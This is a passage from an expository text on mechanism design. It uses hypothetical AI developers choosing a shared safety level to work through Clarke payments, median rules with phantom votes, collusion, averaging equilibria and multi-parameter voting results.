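Adding up costs also avoids the voting cycle among F, G and H, because totals can always be ranked. Their reported costs total 25.0 at the low level, 24.4 at medium and 29.2 at high, so medium wins. H pays 4.4 because F and G alone would have chosen low. But the total of 24.4 combines F's belief about the medium level with the incompatible belief held by G and H. If F were right, H would have paid to move from a level that cost it 11 to one that actually cost it 14. Clarke's payments make honest reporting safe under private values, but they do not help H learn what F knows.

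### Money that the group cannot keep

The developers cannot simply share E's payment of 8.85 units, because one of them could then gain by lying. Suppose they divide it equally, so that each receives 1.77. A could then claim that any level above 3 would cost it an additional 40 units, perhaps because of delays to its product. Level 7 would still have the lowest total, but E's payment would rise to 48.85 and each refund to 9.77. A would gain 8 units without changing the safety level.

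Economists looked for a better way to refund the payments. In the late 1970s, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that, when participants may have any valuations, no scheme can at once always choose the best option, make truthful reporting a dominant strategy and have payments that add up to zero. Their main step was proving that only payments of Groves's form meet the first two requirements.

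An example with two developers shows why payments of that form cannot always balance. The developers add a check if their combined gain from it is positive. Each either gains 1 or loses 1 from the check, so there are four possible cases. Under Groves's formula, if they add the check, each developer receives the other's reported gain. Whether or not they add it, each also receives an amount that depends only on the other's report. The two developers' payments therefore add up to the combined gain from the decision plus these two amounts. The combined gain is 2 if both developers gain from the check, and zero in the other three cases because they don't add it.

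The payments cannot balance in all four cases. If they did, the further amounts would have to total −2 across the case where both gain and the case where both lose, because the combined gains there come to 2. Across the two cases where one gains and the other loses, the combined gains come to 0, so the further amounts would have to total 0. But the two totals must be equal, because both pairs of cases include the same further amounts, each of them appearing once for a report of a gain and once for a report of a loss.

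Tideman and Tullock accept the surplus and recommend wasting it or giving it to people who do not vote. They also mention that two communities could exchange their surpluses. They consider the amounts too small to matter, because they estimate that the total is about as large as one voter's ordinary tax, which would have been around $2,000 for a vote on the whole US federal budget. Clarke calculates that the excess is at most 0.05% of the cost of supply when there are more than ten participants and their assigned and actual prices differ by ten per cent on average.

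The constructed group is smaller and far more unequal. E's payment equals a quarter of the 35 units that the five developers spend on checks. If they destroyed the money, their total cost would be 49.8, much less than the 110.1 under the median rule. Any fixed level from 5 to 9, with no payments, would have cost them even less, but they would have to guess such a level without reliable reports. It might be better to use the money to compensate members of the public whom dangerous actions could harm, since the public does not vote and the developers would get nothing back.

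### Collusion and uncompensated losses

Truth is the best report for a developer acting alone, but two developers acting together may do better by lying. Suppose the group asks only for stakes and works out the costs itself, and D and E agree to report 500 each. Level 7 still has the lowest total, and the group would still choose it if either one were left out, so neither pays. E saves 8.85 units and can give D part of this. Clarke argued that the group would still choose the optimal level under such side arrangements.

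D and E can do even better if both report 1,010. The level then rises to 8, and again nobody pays. D and E's combined cost is 18.89, compared with 19.78 when both report 500 and 28.63 when both report honestly. A, B and C each lose about one unit.

The danger is greater if the group lets developers report any list of costs. Suppose A and B each claim that every level above 3 would cost them an additional 200 units. The level drops to 3, and E's cost rises to 90.50. Neither A nor B pays, because the other's claim alone would have kept the level at 3. Two developers with little at stake could therefore undo a scheme the group introduced to help the developer with the most to lose.

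Tideman and Tullock acknowledge the problem and calculate that each member's gain from a coalition grows with the square of the number of its other members. They still suspect that their process is less open to coalitions than most voting methods. Coalition members also have a reason to break their promises. If D secretly returned to its true stake while E reported 1,010, D's cost would fall from 8.16 to 7.34. But collusion is a more serious objection here than in a national vote, because five companies that deal with one another every week have many ways to reward a partner that keeps its word.

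Some developers also lose without collusion. The move from level 3 to level 7 still leaves A, B and C worse off, and they receive no compensation. A and B would even prefer to have no review service, which would cost them 3 and 6 units. Under Clarke's payments, a developer is never worse off than if it had stayed silent while the others reported, but it can be worse off than if the group had never adopted the scheme. Tideman and Tullock explain that compensation would encourage people who expect to lose to overstate their losses. They note that majority rule also leaves losers uncompensated, and suggest constitutional limits on what the group may decide. For the developers, that could be a cap on the safety level.

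*Some Limitations of Demand Revealing Processes* adds that the payments can bankrupt some participants. A developer never pays more than it says the change is worth to it, but that value may come from avoiding expected losses, which does not provide cash. A small company with valuable data could owe more than it has in the bank.

Large payments also weaken the assumption that money has a constant value. Tideman and Tullock describe a voter who would pay $22 to move from option C to B and $32 to move from B to A, but only $50 for the whole move, because paying the first sum leaves the voter poorer. Voters submit a single list of values, which cannot match all three amounts, so this voter has to approximate.

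### Balancing the budget on average

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet (1979) balanced the payments by weakening the requirement of dominance. Under their scheme, truth is the best report on average if the others are honest and everyone knows how likely the others' possible valuations are. Each participant pays for the expected harm from its report, rather than the harm it causes given the others' actual reports.

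Two more hypothetical developers, J and K, are deciding whether to add one check. With the check, J would lose either 1 or 5 units and K would gain either 3 or 7. Each developer's two figures are equally likely, independently of the other's, and only that developer knows which is true. They should add the check unless J would lose 5 and K would gain 3. Without payments, J would always claim a loss of 5 and K a gain of 7.

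If J reports 1, the two will add the check whatever K reports, and K's expected gain is 5. If J reports 5, they will add it only when K reports 7, and K's expected gain falls by 1.5 units to 3.5. If K reports 7 instead of 3, J's expected loss rises by 2.5 units, from 0.5 to 3. So K pays J 1.5 units if J reports the smaller loss, and another 2.5 units if K reports the larger gain.

| Reports | Add the check? | K pays J |
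|---|---|---|
| J loses 1, K gains 3 | Yes | 1.5 |
| J loses 1, K gains 7 | Yes | 4.0 |
| J loses 5, K gains 3 | No | 0.0 |
| J loses 5, K gains 7 | Yes | 2.5 |

Everything K pays goes to J, so nothing is left over. Both also do better by reporting honestly. If J's true loss is 5, for instance, an honest report costs it 1.25 units on average, while claiming a loss of 1 would cost it 2.25. In larger groups, the others fund each participant's payment in equal shares. The budget then balances, and nobody can change what they contribute to the others' payments by changing their own report.

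The weaker guarantee matters when J knows more than the scheme assumes. Suppose J would lose 5 and has found out that K will report 7. They will add the check whatever J says, and J can collect 4 units instead of 2.5 by claiming a loss of only 1. J would gain by lying even if it only thought K was more than 70% likely to report 7. AI developers disagree about the risks partly because they hold different evidence, so assuming that they share the same estimates of one another's stakes is optimistic. The scheme also does not ensure that everyone gains, as J's average loss of 1.25 units shows.

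### Wilson's syndicates

In 1968, the American economist Robert Wilson studied syndicates, groups whose members make a risky decision together and divide the resulting money. Under certain conditions, sharing the money removes the members' disagreement about which decision to make, so the group needs no rule for settling it.

Suppose member i values an amount of money x by the exponential utility function

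u_i(x) = −e^(−x/t_i)

where t_i is its risk tolerance, measured in money. It is roughly the largest sum that the member would accept as the prize in a gamble with equal chances of winning that sum and losing half of it. Let T be the sum of all the members' tolerances, and let X be the group's uncertain gain or loss. Each member receives the share t_i/T of X, plus a fixed payment k_i, which may be negative. The fixed payments add up to zero. Member i's utility is then

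−e^(−k_i/t_i) × e^(−X/T)

The first factor does not depend on the group's decision. If the members hold the same beliefs about X, they all rank the possible decisions by the expected value of −e^(−X/T). They therefore all prefer the choice that a single decision-maker with tolerance T would make.

For example, suppose five developers have tolerances of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 million dollars, and can undertake a venture with equal chances of earning 100 million and losing 60 million. Each would refuse it alone. Their combined tolerance is 200 million, and together they value the venture as much as a certain gain of 4.4 million. The least tolerant developer takes 5% of the result, so it would gain 5 million or lose 3 million, and it also favours the venture.

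Developers A to E are risk-neutral, so any fixed shares of the group's total cost would lead them to want the same level. If each bore a fifth, they would all want level 7. A would then bear 8.19 units, compared with 3.38 at the median level, so it would probably join such a pool only if E paid it to.

The agreement depends on the group knowing its members' tolerances. In the venture above, the least tolerant member would gain by reporting a tolerance of 8 million instead of 10 million. Its share would fall to about 4%, and the venture would be worth 0.29 million to it instead of 0.22 million. If one member thinks a loss is three times as likely as the others do, sharing the loss in proportion to risk tolerance will also not make that member want the same number of checks as the others.

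The result fails for a catastrophe that money cannot compensate for, even when everyone holds the same beliefs and reports honestly. The syndicate works because its members can transfer losses among themselves until each bears the share it is best able to bear. They cannot transfer a death this way, and if the catastrophe destroys the companies, there may be nobody left to pay.

Suppose that, in the formula, a catastrophe gives member i a utility of −D_i whatever payments it has received. Each additional check now reduces both an ordinary money risk that the members share and a probability of suffering D_i that they do not share. How much a member will spend to reduce that probability depends on D_i relative to the factor e^(−k_i/t_i), so members with different values of D_i generally want different safety levels again. Suitable fixed payments could in principle restore agreement, but to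 calculate them the group would need to know every D_i, and each member would have a reason to misstate its own.

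## Truthful rules for one parameter and for several, 1980 to 1997

Developers that share a safety level may be unwilling to pay one another large sums over it. If their preferences are single-peaked, they can use rules that require no payments and under which no developer gains by misreporting its preferences. In 1980, the economist Hervé Moulin identified all such rules that treat participants equally and never select a level when everyone would prefer another. They are all versions of the median. Research on groups that set several parameters at once has mostly produced negative results.

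### Misreporting under the median rule

Suppose the median report is m and a developer's peak lies above m. Any report at or above m leaves the median at m. A report below m either changes nothing or lowers the median, which moves it further from the developer's peak. The same argument, reversed, applies to a developer whose peak lies below m, and a developer whose peak is m already has its favourite level. The median rule is therefore strategy-proof.

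Groups cannot all gain by misreporting either. Suppose several developers change their reports together and the median rises from m. At least one of them must have moved its report from m or below to above m. That developer's peak is at or below m, so the higher level leaves it worse off. The same reasoning applies in reverse if the median falls. Economists call a rule group strategy-proof if no group can misreport to the benefit of all its members. Clarke's payments lack this property, because A and B could both gain by claiming 200 more units each.

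The guarantee does not cover bribes. The median level of 3 costs E 90.50 units. If C reported 5 instead of 3, the median would rise to 5, which would cost C about 0.9 units and save E about 63.6. E could pay C two units for the false report, and both would be better off.

### Moulin's theorem

In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) considered rules that ask each participant only for its peak. A rule is anonymous if it makes no difference who submitted which report, and efficient if no other level would be better for some participants and worse for none than the level the rule chooses. Moulin showed that, for n participants, the strategy-proof, anonymous and efficient rules are exactly those that add n − 1 phantom votes to the n reports and take the median of all 2n − 1 numbers. Phantom votes are fixed numbers that the group chooses before anyone reports.

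The five constructed developers therefore have four phantoms to place. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 12.

| Phantoms | All nine numbers in order | Level | Developers needed for a stricter level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, **1**, 2, 3, 5, 9 | 1 | all five |
| 0, 0, 12, 12 | 0, 0, 1, 2, **3**, 5, 9, 12, 12 | 3 | three |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, **4**, 4, 4, 5, 9 | 4 | one up to level 4, all five above it |
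| 0, 12, 12, 12 | 0, 1, 2, 3, **5**, 9, 12, 12, 12 | 5 | two |
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 1, 2, 3, 5, **9**, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 9 | one |

The last column follows from the definition of the median. The median of nine numbers is at least x when at least five of them are, so each phantom at or above x lowers by one the number of developers whose peaks must be at least x. Four phantoms at 0 give the minimum of the peaks, and four at 12 give the maximum. Four phantoms at 4 make 4 the default, and the group leaves it only if all five developers want to move in the same direction.

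These rules are strategy-proof for the same reason as the plain median, since a phantom is equivalent to a voter whose report never changes. They are efficient because there are fewer phantoms (n − 1) than reports (n), which keeps the outcome between the lowest and highest peaks.

The harder half of the proof shows that no other rules qualify. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark 2011) gives a full version. The main idea is that a developer achieves nothing by making an extreme report. Suppose a developer reports 7 and the outcome is 4. If another report would raise the outcome, to 6 or to 11, then some developer with a peak at 7 would prefer that result and would misreport. So the developer cannot raise the outcome. Changing the report from 7 to 9 cannot lower it either, because if the outcome fell to 2, a developer whose true peak was 9 would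 gain by reporting 7 and getting 4. The outcome therefore stays the same as long as the report stays above it. A similar argument shows that raising a report never lowers the outcome.

Let q_k be the outcome when k developers report the top of the scale and the others report the bottom. The rule is anonymous, so it does not matter which k developers report the top. The numbers q_1 to q_(n−1) never decrease as k increases, and they are the phantoms.

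Suppose the outcome x differs from every report, with k reports above x and n − k below. Because the rule is efficient, at least one report lies on each side. Moving the higher reports to the top of the scale and the lower ones to the bottom does not change the outcome, so x equals q_k. Among the other phantoms, k − 1 lie at or below x and n − 1 − k lie at or above it. With the reports included, n − 1 of the other numbers lie at or below x and n − 1 lie at or above it, so x is the median of all 2n − 1.

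If x does coincide with some reports, let a be the number of reports above x and b the number below. We again move these to the ends of the scale. Moving the reports at x to the bottom as well cannot raise the outcome, so q_a is at most x. Moving them to the top instead cannot lower it, so q_(n−b) is at least x. At least a phantoms are therefore at or below x, and at least b are at or above it. With the reports included, at least n of the 2n − 1 numbers are at or below x and at least n are at or above it, so x is again the median.

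The proof also suggests how a group might choose its phantoms. For each k, the group can ask what level it would want if k members preferred the maximum and the rest preferred the minimum. The best choice depends on what the group knows about its members beforehand.

Weymark shows that Moulin didn't need to consider only rules based on peaks. If a rule is strategy-proof and efficient for all single-peaked preferences, its outcome can depend only on the peaks. Collecting the developers' complete cost tables would therefore not help. E's stake is 700, but its peak would also be 9 with a stake of 513, so without payments no such rule can give it more influence for the larger stake.

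Phantoms also help when the number of developers is even. When C left the group, taking the midpoint of the two middle reports gave D a reason to misreport. Adding three phantoms to four developers' reports makes seven numbers, so there is a single middle one. With phantoms at 0, 4 and 12, the peaks 1, 2, 5 and 9 lead to level 4, and no developer can gain by misreporting.

A group that gives up efficiency can use n + 1 phantoms. For example, adding three phantoms at 6 and three at 12 gives the five developers' median rule a minimum of 6. If all five had peaks of 5 or less, they would still get 6, although they would all prefer 5. That inefficiency could be acceptable if the minimum protects members of the public, who do not vote.

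A few more rules become strategy-proof if the group knows more about its members' preferences. *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters* (Border and Jordan, 1981) gives an example for voters who care only about the distance between the outcome and their peak. Adapted to the review service, the rule would give either two checks or eight, with eight if at least two developers reported more than 5, the midpoint. Developers who cared only about distance would report honestly. D would report 6 instead of an honest 5, because reporting 5 would leave the service with two checks, which cost D 12.00, while eight cost it 8.16.

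### Rules that treat participants differently

A group may want to give some members more votes, perhaps in proportion to the number of agents they run. Suppose A, B and C have one vote each, D has two and E has four. The group then counts D's report twice and E's four times, and the median of the nine votes is 5. Members still can't gain by misreporting, as long as nobody's number of votes depends on what it reports.

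The consortium of oil companies that produced Iran's oil from 1954 set its annual output with a rule of this kind. It weighted each member's vote by the member's fixed share and adopted the highest output that members holding at least 70% of the shares had matched or exceeded in their votes. With the votes above, the same threshold would lead the five developers to level 3, since C, D and E hold 78% of the votes and D and E hold only 67%.

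Moulin also described all the strategy-proof rules based on peaks that need not be anonymous or efficient. As Weymark presents them, such a rule has a fixed number a_S for every possible set S of participants, including the empty set, and selects

min over all S of max(a_S, the highest peak in S)

The number a_S is the outcome when the members of S report the bottom of the scale and everyone else reports the top. A larger set's number must be no higher than that of any smaller set it contains. Five developers have 32 possible sets, so the group would have to choose 32 numbers. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) likewise shows that the outcomes at these extreme reports determine the whole rule. If the rule is anonymous, only the size of S matters, and the 32 numbers reduce to six phantoms.

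Weymark also describes an equivalent form that is easier to use, which Salvador Barberà, Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti introduced in 1993. For each level, the group lists the coalitions that can insist on at least that level. A coalition that can insist on one level can also insist on any lower one, and adding members never takes that ability away. The outcome is the highest level for which the developers who want at least that level form a listed coalition.

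For example, the five developers could agree that any three can insist on any level and that E alone can insist on levels up to 6. If they all report honestly, the outcome is 6 and the total cost is 41.9, close to the minimum of 40.9. But the group would have to know before the vote that E has by far the most to lose. If the group gave this power to A instead, whose peak is 1, the outcome would remain 3.

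### Where strategic averaging ends

If the group averages reports between 0 and 12 and all five developers exaggerate, the average settles at 4.8, with A, B and C reporting 0 and D and E reporting 12. A, B and C want a lower level but cannot report less than 0. D and E want a higher one, though D only slightly, and cannot report more than 12. No developer can move the average closer to the level it wants, so these reports are an equilibrium.

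No other outcome can occur in equilibrium. In any equilibrium, developers whose peaks lie above the outcome must report 12, and those whose peaks lie below it must report 0. Suppose two equilibria had different outcomes. In the one with the higher outcome, only developers with peaks at or above that outcome can report more than 0. Their peaks also lie above the lower outcome, so they all report 12 in the other equilibrium. The average there would then be at least as high as in the first equilibrium, which contradicts the assumption that it is lower.

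The general result comes from Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, which appeared in a journal in 2005. They allow participants to have different weights in the average. Arrange the participants from the highest peak, b_1, to the lowest, b_n. Let W_i be the combined weight of the first i, and let c be the highest report allowed, with 0 as the lowest. If c is at least as high as the lowest peak, the equilibrium outcome is

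median(b_1, …, b_n, cW_1, …, cW_(n−1))

This has the same form as Moulin's rules, and Renault and Trannoy thank Moulin for a suggestion that led to it. With five equal weights and a limit of 12, the phantoms are 2.4, 4.8, 7.2 and 9.6. The nine numbers in order are 1, 2, 2.4, 3, 4.8, 5, 7.2, 9 and 9.6, and the middle one is 4.8.

The limit on reports therefore has a large effect on the outcome. If developers could report up to 24, the two lowest phantoms would be 4.8 and 9.6, and the outcome would be 5. E would report 24, D, whose peak is 5, would report 1, and the other three would report 0, bringing the average to exactly 5. With a limit of 60, E would report 45 while the other four reported 0, and the outcome would be E's peak of 9. A group that allows very high reports but none below 0 in effect lets its most cautious member decide the outcome.

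Renault and Trannoy describe how households in Ontario and Saskatchewan can choose whether their property tax funds the public school board or a separate one. The overall split is an average of their choices, weighted by how much tax each pays. A minority therefore gets some funding, whereas a majority vote between two kinds of school could leave it with none.

When people report strategically, the average of their reports does not usually equal the average of their true peaks, but it may be fairly close. In *Assessing the extent of strategic manipulation* (2011), Renault and Trannoy calculate that if the average peak is at the middle of the scale, the equilibrium outcome in a very large group lies within about a fifth of the scale's length of the middle. On a scale from 0 to 12 with an average peak of 6, the outcome would lie between about 3.6 and 8.4, while the weighted median could be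 anywhere on the scale.

The equilibrium assumes that the developers know one another's peaks. D needs this knowledge to see that it should report 1 when the limit is 24. The group can reach the same outcome without this knowledge by asking for honest peaks and applying the median with evenly spaced phantoms. Jennings and colleagues prove that this is the only strategy-proof rule that is also proportional, meaning that it gives the true average whenever every peak is at one end of the scale or the other. If two developers wanted 12 checks and three wanted none, the rule would choose 4.8.

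A group has limited scope to do better by tolerating misreports and designing a procedure with a good equilibrium. According to Núñez and Xefteris (2017), in *Implementation via approval mechanisms*, when preferences are single-peaked, the welfare optima a group can reach in equilibrium practically coincide with the outcomes of medians with phantoms.

### Several parameters at once

Besides the number of checks in a review service, the group may have to decide how many people review flagged actions or how much money an agent can spend. Moulin expected the extension to two dimensions to be difficult, partly because single-peakedness does not carry over directly.

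Border and Jordan gave an answer in the same paper, which became a journal article in 1983. Preferences are separable if what a participant wants for one parameter does not depend on the values of the others. A rule respects unanimity if it chooses a point whenever that point is everyone's ideal. Border and Jordan showed that when preferences are separable with a single ideal point, a strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity must decide each parameter separately, using only the participants' ideal values for that parameter. The group can therefore take a median for each parameter, and can use different phantoms for each.

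Separability is a demanding assumption, because safeguards often substitute for one another. Suppose three hypothetical developers, P, Q and R, must set the number of automated checks, x, and the number of human reviewers, y. P's ideal is four of each, and its loss is

(x − 4)² + (y − 4)² + (x − 4)(y − 4)

The last term means that P wants more checks if it gets fewer reviewers. Q wants neither checks nor reviewers, and R wants eight checks and no reviewers. If all three report honestly, the medians are four checks and no reviewers, and P's loss is 16. If P asks for six checks instead, the median number of checks rises to six and P's loss falls to 4 + 16 − 8 = 12.

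A different rule would not solve this problem, because Border and Jordan show that if preferences may include even small interactions of this kind, the only strategy-proof rules that respect unanimity are dictatorships. Lin Zhou proved a related result in 1991. Chen and Wang (2026) summarise it in *Truthful compromise and insurance on a sphere* as dictatorship on a rich domain of continuous convex preferences.

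Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti found a somewhat weaker condition than separability that still allows truthful voting on each parameter. A participant must prefer one option to another if, on every parameter, the first lies between the participant's ideal and the second or equals one of them. P violates this condition because it prefers six checks with no reviewers to four checks with no reviewers, even though the option with four checks lies between P's ideal and the option with six.

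Even when honest reporting is safe, voting on each parameter separately can produce a result that everyone dislikes. Suppose three developers must set three safeguards, each at a strength between 0 and 1. Each developer wants a different safeguard at 1 and the other two at 0. The reports for every safeguard are then 1, 0 and 0, so every median is 0 and the group adopts no safeguards at all. If each developer judges outcomes by their straight-line distance from its ideal, this puts everyone at a distance of 1. Setting every safeguard to one third would reduce the distance to

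√((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²) = 0.82

All three developers would prefer this compromise.

Phantoms can fix this case but not the general problem. With phantoms at 1/3 and 2/3 for each safeguard, the median of 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 is 1/3, as everyone would like. But suppose each developer wants a different safeguard at 2/3 and the other two at 1/3. The rule then sets every safeguard to 1/3, which is 0.33 from each developer's ideal. All three developers would prefer setting every safeguard to 4/9, which is 0.27 from each ideal.

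With an odd number of developers, no phantoms and only two parameters, the developers never all want the same change from the ordinary medians. Any change raises or lowers each parameter. For each parameter, a majority of developers have ideals at the median or on the side away from the change. Any two majorities share at least one member, and the change cannot bring the outcome closer to that member's ideal. With three parameters, the three majorities may have no member in common. For each safeguard in the example, two developers want 0, but no developer wants 0 for all three.

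The conclusion also depends on how developers measure distance. If they add up the differences on the three safeguards (city-block distance), the compromise is 4/3 from each ideal, while having no safeguards is only 1 from each. The medians always minimise the sum of these distances across developers, so no alternative could then be better for everyone. Straight-line distance is more plausible if a large shortfall in one safeguard is worse than several small ones.

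*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) applies separate voting to disagreements about how an AI model should behave. It treats each situation in which the model must choose between two responses as a separate issue, and defines a person's welfare as their average benefit across all these situations. When a majority vote decides each situation, no one can lose by voting honestly, provided that the vote counts only which response people prefer and not how strongly. Counting strength would encourage people to exaggerate.

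Losing information about the strength of preferences can leave every developer worse off. Suppose each of three proposed checks makes one developer 3 units better off and each of the other two 1 unit worse off. A majority rejects every check, although adopting all three would leave each developer 1 unit better off. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that random dictatorship, which draws lots to choose who decides, as in Gibbard's later result, is strategy-proof in their setting. Here it would adopt only the chosen developer's check and give each developer an expected gain of a third of a unit.

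They prove that every strategy-proof procedure in their setting is equivalent to offering each participant a menu of possible model behaviours and choosing that participant's favourite from it. The menu may depend on the other participants' reports, but not on the participant's own. The result does not establish which menus are compatible with one another. They also note that a complete description of strategy-proof rules for participants who maximise expected utility remains an open problem, even with finitely many options.

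### Constraints and fixed budgets

Separate votes can also lead to a combination that the group cannot carry out. Suppose the service can run at most two of three safeguards, U, V and W. One developer wants U and V, another wants V and W, and the third wants U and W. Two of the three developers support each safeguard, so majority voting adopts all three. If the group instead adopted a safeguard only when everyone wanted it, the outcome would always be feasible, since it could never include more than any one developer asked for. Under the condition that Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti identified, developers would still have nothing to gain by voting dishonestly. But with the preferences above, the group would adopt no safeguards, although every developer wants two.

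Barberà, Jordi Massó and Alejandro Neme examined this problem in *Voting under Constraints* (1997). Strategy-proof rules still use a generalised median for each parameter, but the coalitions that decide the different parameters must be compatible, so that the outcome is always feasible. This requirement becomes stricter as the range of possible preferences grows. With unrestricted preferences, only dictatorships satisfy it, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem follows as a special case.

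A more useful result applies to fixed budgets. Suppose three developers must divide 100 hours of expert time among three safeguards, and propose the divisions 70–20–10, 60–30–10 and 20–20–60. The medians are 60, 20 and 10, which leaves ten hours unassigned. Rupert Freeman, David Pennock, Dominik Peters and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan solved this problem in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) with moving-phantom rules, which add phantoms to the reports for every safeguard and raise the phantoms together until the medians add up to the budget.

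One version for three developers uses four phantoms at 0, u, 2u and 3u, each capped at 100. As u rises from zero, the medians rise or stay the same. At u = 25 the phantoms are 0, 25, 50 and 75, and the medians are as follows.

| Safeguard | Reports and phantoms in order | Median |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 20, 25, **50**, 60, 70, 75 | 50 |
| Second | 0, 20, 20, **25**, 30, 50, 75 | 25 |
| Third | 0, 10, 10, **25**, 50, 60, 75 | 25 |

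The medians now add up to 100 and are close to the average of the proposals, which is 50, 23.3 and 26.7. If each developer instead wanted to spend everything on a different safeguard, this rule would give each safeguard a third of the budget.

Developers cannot gain by misreporting if they judge a division by its city-block distance from their ideal. Suppose one developer misreports while the phantoms stay where they are. Each safeguard then has an ordinary median, which can only stay the same or move away from the developer's ideal. If the medians move by d hours in total, their sum misses the budget by at most d hours. The phantoms then move to correct this, shifting the medians by a total equal to the discrepancy. This brings the outcome at most d hours closer to the developer's ideal, which at best cancels the loss from misreporting.

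The proof fails for straight-line distance. Suppose two developers propose their true ideals, 20–60–20 and 0–50–50. The corresponding rule for two developers gives 20–50–30. If the first developer reports 30–50–20 instead, the result is 25–50–25. The city-block distance from the first developer's true ideal remains 20, but the straight-line distance falls from 14.1 to 12.2, so a developer who measures by straight-line distance gains by misreporting.

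This version can also be inefficient. If two developers propose 80–0–20 and 80–20–0, they get 60–20–20, although both want 80 hours for the first safeguard and would prefer 80–10–10. One moving-phantom rule avoids such results by minimising the total city-block distance from the proposals, but it gives minorities less weight. If two developers want all 100 hours for the first safeguard and a third wants them all for the second, this rule gives everything to the first, whereas the version described above would divide the hours two to one.

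Chen and Wang consider a different constraint. Suppose a group must choose the weights of several indicators in a public evaluation index, and the squares of the weights must add up to one. The possible choices form a sphere, so simple averaging is ruled out because the average of two different choices lies inside the sphere. Participants judge a choice by its alignment with their ideal. Alignment is 1 for the ideal itself, 0 for a choice at right angles to it and −1 for the opposite choice. The group may choose by lottery, but the rule must make honesty best for every participant who values higher alignment and does not seek risk.

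With two or three indicators, any such rule that is also efficient is a random dictatorship with fixed probabilities. With four or more, compromise is possible if the group requires efficiency only when its members hold at most two different positions. If the group also requires efficiency when they hold three, random dictatorship is again the only possibility.

Suppose three equally large camps have ideals that lie in one plane at angles of 120 degrees. Random dictatorship gives each participant an alignment of 1 with probability one third and −1/2 with probability two thirds. The average is 0, but a risk-averse participant would prefer a compromise that gives 0 for certain. The group can guarantee 0 by choosing at random among directions at right angles to all three ideals. With three indicators, such directions exist when the ideals lie in one plane. But a rule has to work for all reports,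 and when the three ideals do not lie in one plane, such directions exist only if there are at least four indicators.

Chen and Wang's rule draws a committee by lot and constructs a compromise among its members' reports. The committee has an odd number of members, smaller than the number of indicators. With four indicators, it has three members. If each camp has one participant, everyone is on the committee and gets an alignment of 0 for certain. If each camp has two participants, the committee includes one member from each camp only 40% of the time. Otherwise two members come from the same camp, and that camp gets its ideal, so much of the risk remains. By Chen and Wang's bound, 54 indicators are enough to cut each participant's loss from this risk to at most a tenth of the loss under random dictatorship, however large the three camps are.

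## Which truthful rule to choose, 2009 to 2017

Moulin's theorem allows five developers choosing among nine safety levels to place their four phantoms in 495 different ways. To choose among the resulting rules without payments, the group needs a measure of how good an outcome is. Computer scientists have mostly measured distance from the participants' peaks, and economists have used expected welfare.

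### Distance from the peaks

In *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, which first appeared in 2009, Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013) proposed accepting a less than optimal outcome in return for truthful reports, and calculating how much worse it could be. In their model, people who live along a street must agree on where to put a shared facility, such as a library, and each person's loss is their distance from it. They judge a rule by its approximation ratio, the largest factor by which the loss it produces can exceed the smallest possible loss, wherever people live.

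The median minimises the sum of the distances, so its ratio for that aim is 1. Any move away from it takes the outcome further from a majority and closer only to a minority. In the constructed example, the distances add up to 11 at level 3 and to at least 12 at every other level.

A group might instead want to minimise the largest distance, which protects whoever is furthest from the outcome. The best level is then the midpoint between the lowest and highest peaks. With A's peak at 1 and E's at 9, the midpoint is 5, which leaves each at a distance of 4, whereas the median leaves E at a distance of 6. But choosing the midpoint is not strategy-proof, because E could move the outcome to its own peak of 9 by reporting 17.

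Any level between the lowest and highest peaks has a largest distance of at most twice the optimum, so the median has a ratio of 2. Procaccia and Tennenholtz proved that no strategy-proof rule can guarantee a lower ratio without using chance. Suppose two developers have peaks of 0 and 8, and a rule selects 5. If the second developer's peak were 5, the midpoint would be 2.5, with a largest distance of 2.5. To stay below twice that distance, the rule would have to select a level strictly between 0 and 5. The second developer could then get exactly 5 by reporting 8, so the rule would not be strategy-proof. The same argument works if the rule selects any other level from 4 up for the original peaks, and a mirror-image argument covers lower levels.

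A lottery can do better by selecting the lowest peak with probability 1/4, the highest with probability 1/4 and their midpoint with probability 1/2. In the example, the largest distance is 8 if the lottery selects either end and 4 if it selects the midpoint, so the average is 6, or 1.5 times the optimum of 4. The ratio is the same for any peaks. The median also gives a largest distance of 6 here, but if four developers had a peak of 1 and only E had a peak of 9, it would leave E at a distance of 8.

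The probabilities remove the incentive to exaggerate. If E reports 11 instead of 9, the midpoint moves one step closer to E's peak, which brings the outcome half a step closer on average. But the highest report moves two steps beyond E's peak, which takes the outcome half a step further away on average.

No strategy-proof lottery can guarantee a ratio below 1.5. Suppose two developers have peaks at 0 and 4. Whatever level the lottery selects, its distances from the two peaks add up to at least 4, so one developer, say the second, has an average distance of at least 2. Now suppose the second developer's peak is 8 instead. The outcome must still be at least 2 away from 4 on average, because otherwise a developer with a peak of 4 would gain by reporting 8. Since 4 is the midpoint of the new peaks, the larger of the two developers' distances is always 4 plus the outcome's distance from 4, which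 averages at least 6. The optimum is 4, so the ratio is at least 1.5.

Lotteries help less when the group sets several parameters at once and measures straight-line distance. Hastings and Ivkov (2026), in *Maximum-Cost Strategic Facility Location*, proved that no truthful lottery can keep the ratio a fixed amount below 2 for every number of participants and parameters. The only improvement they report for this setting is a ratio of 2 − 1/n for n participants, or 1.8 for five developers.

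One measure between the sum and the largest distance raises each distance to a power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. Larger values of p give more weight to large distances. *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013) shows that under this measure the median has a ratio of 2^(1 − 1/p), the best of any strategy-proof rule that doesn't use randomness. For p = 2 this is about 1.41. In the constructed example, the median's result is 6% above the optimum.

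### Why distance is a poor measure of safety

These measures treat a level four steps too low as no worse than one four steps too high. E's cost is 10.37 at its peak of nine checks, 26.88 at five and 13.09 at thirteen. Each unnecessary check adds at most one unit to a developer's cost, while each missing check doubles the remaining risk.

| Level selected | Level | Sum of distances | Largest distance | Total cost |
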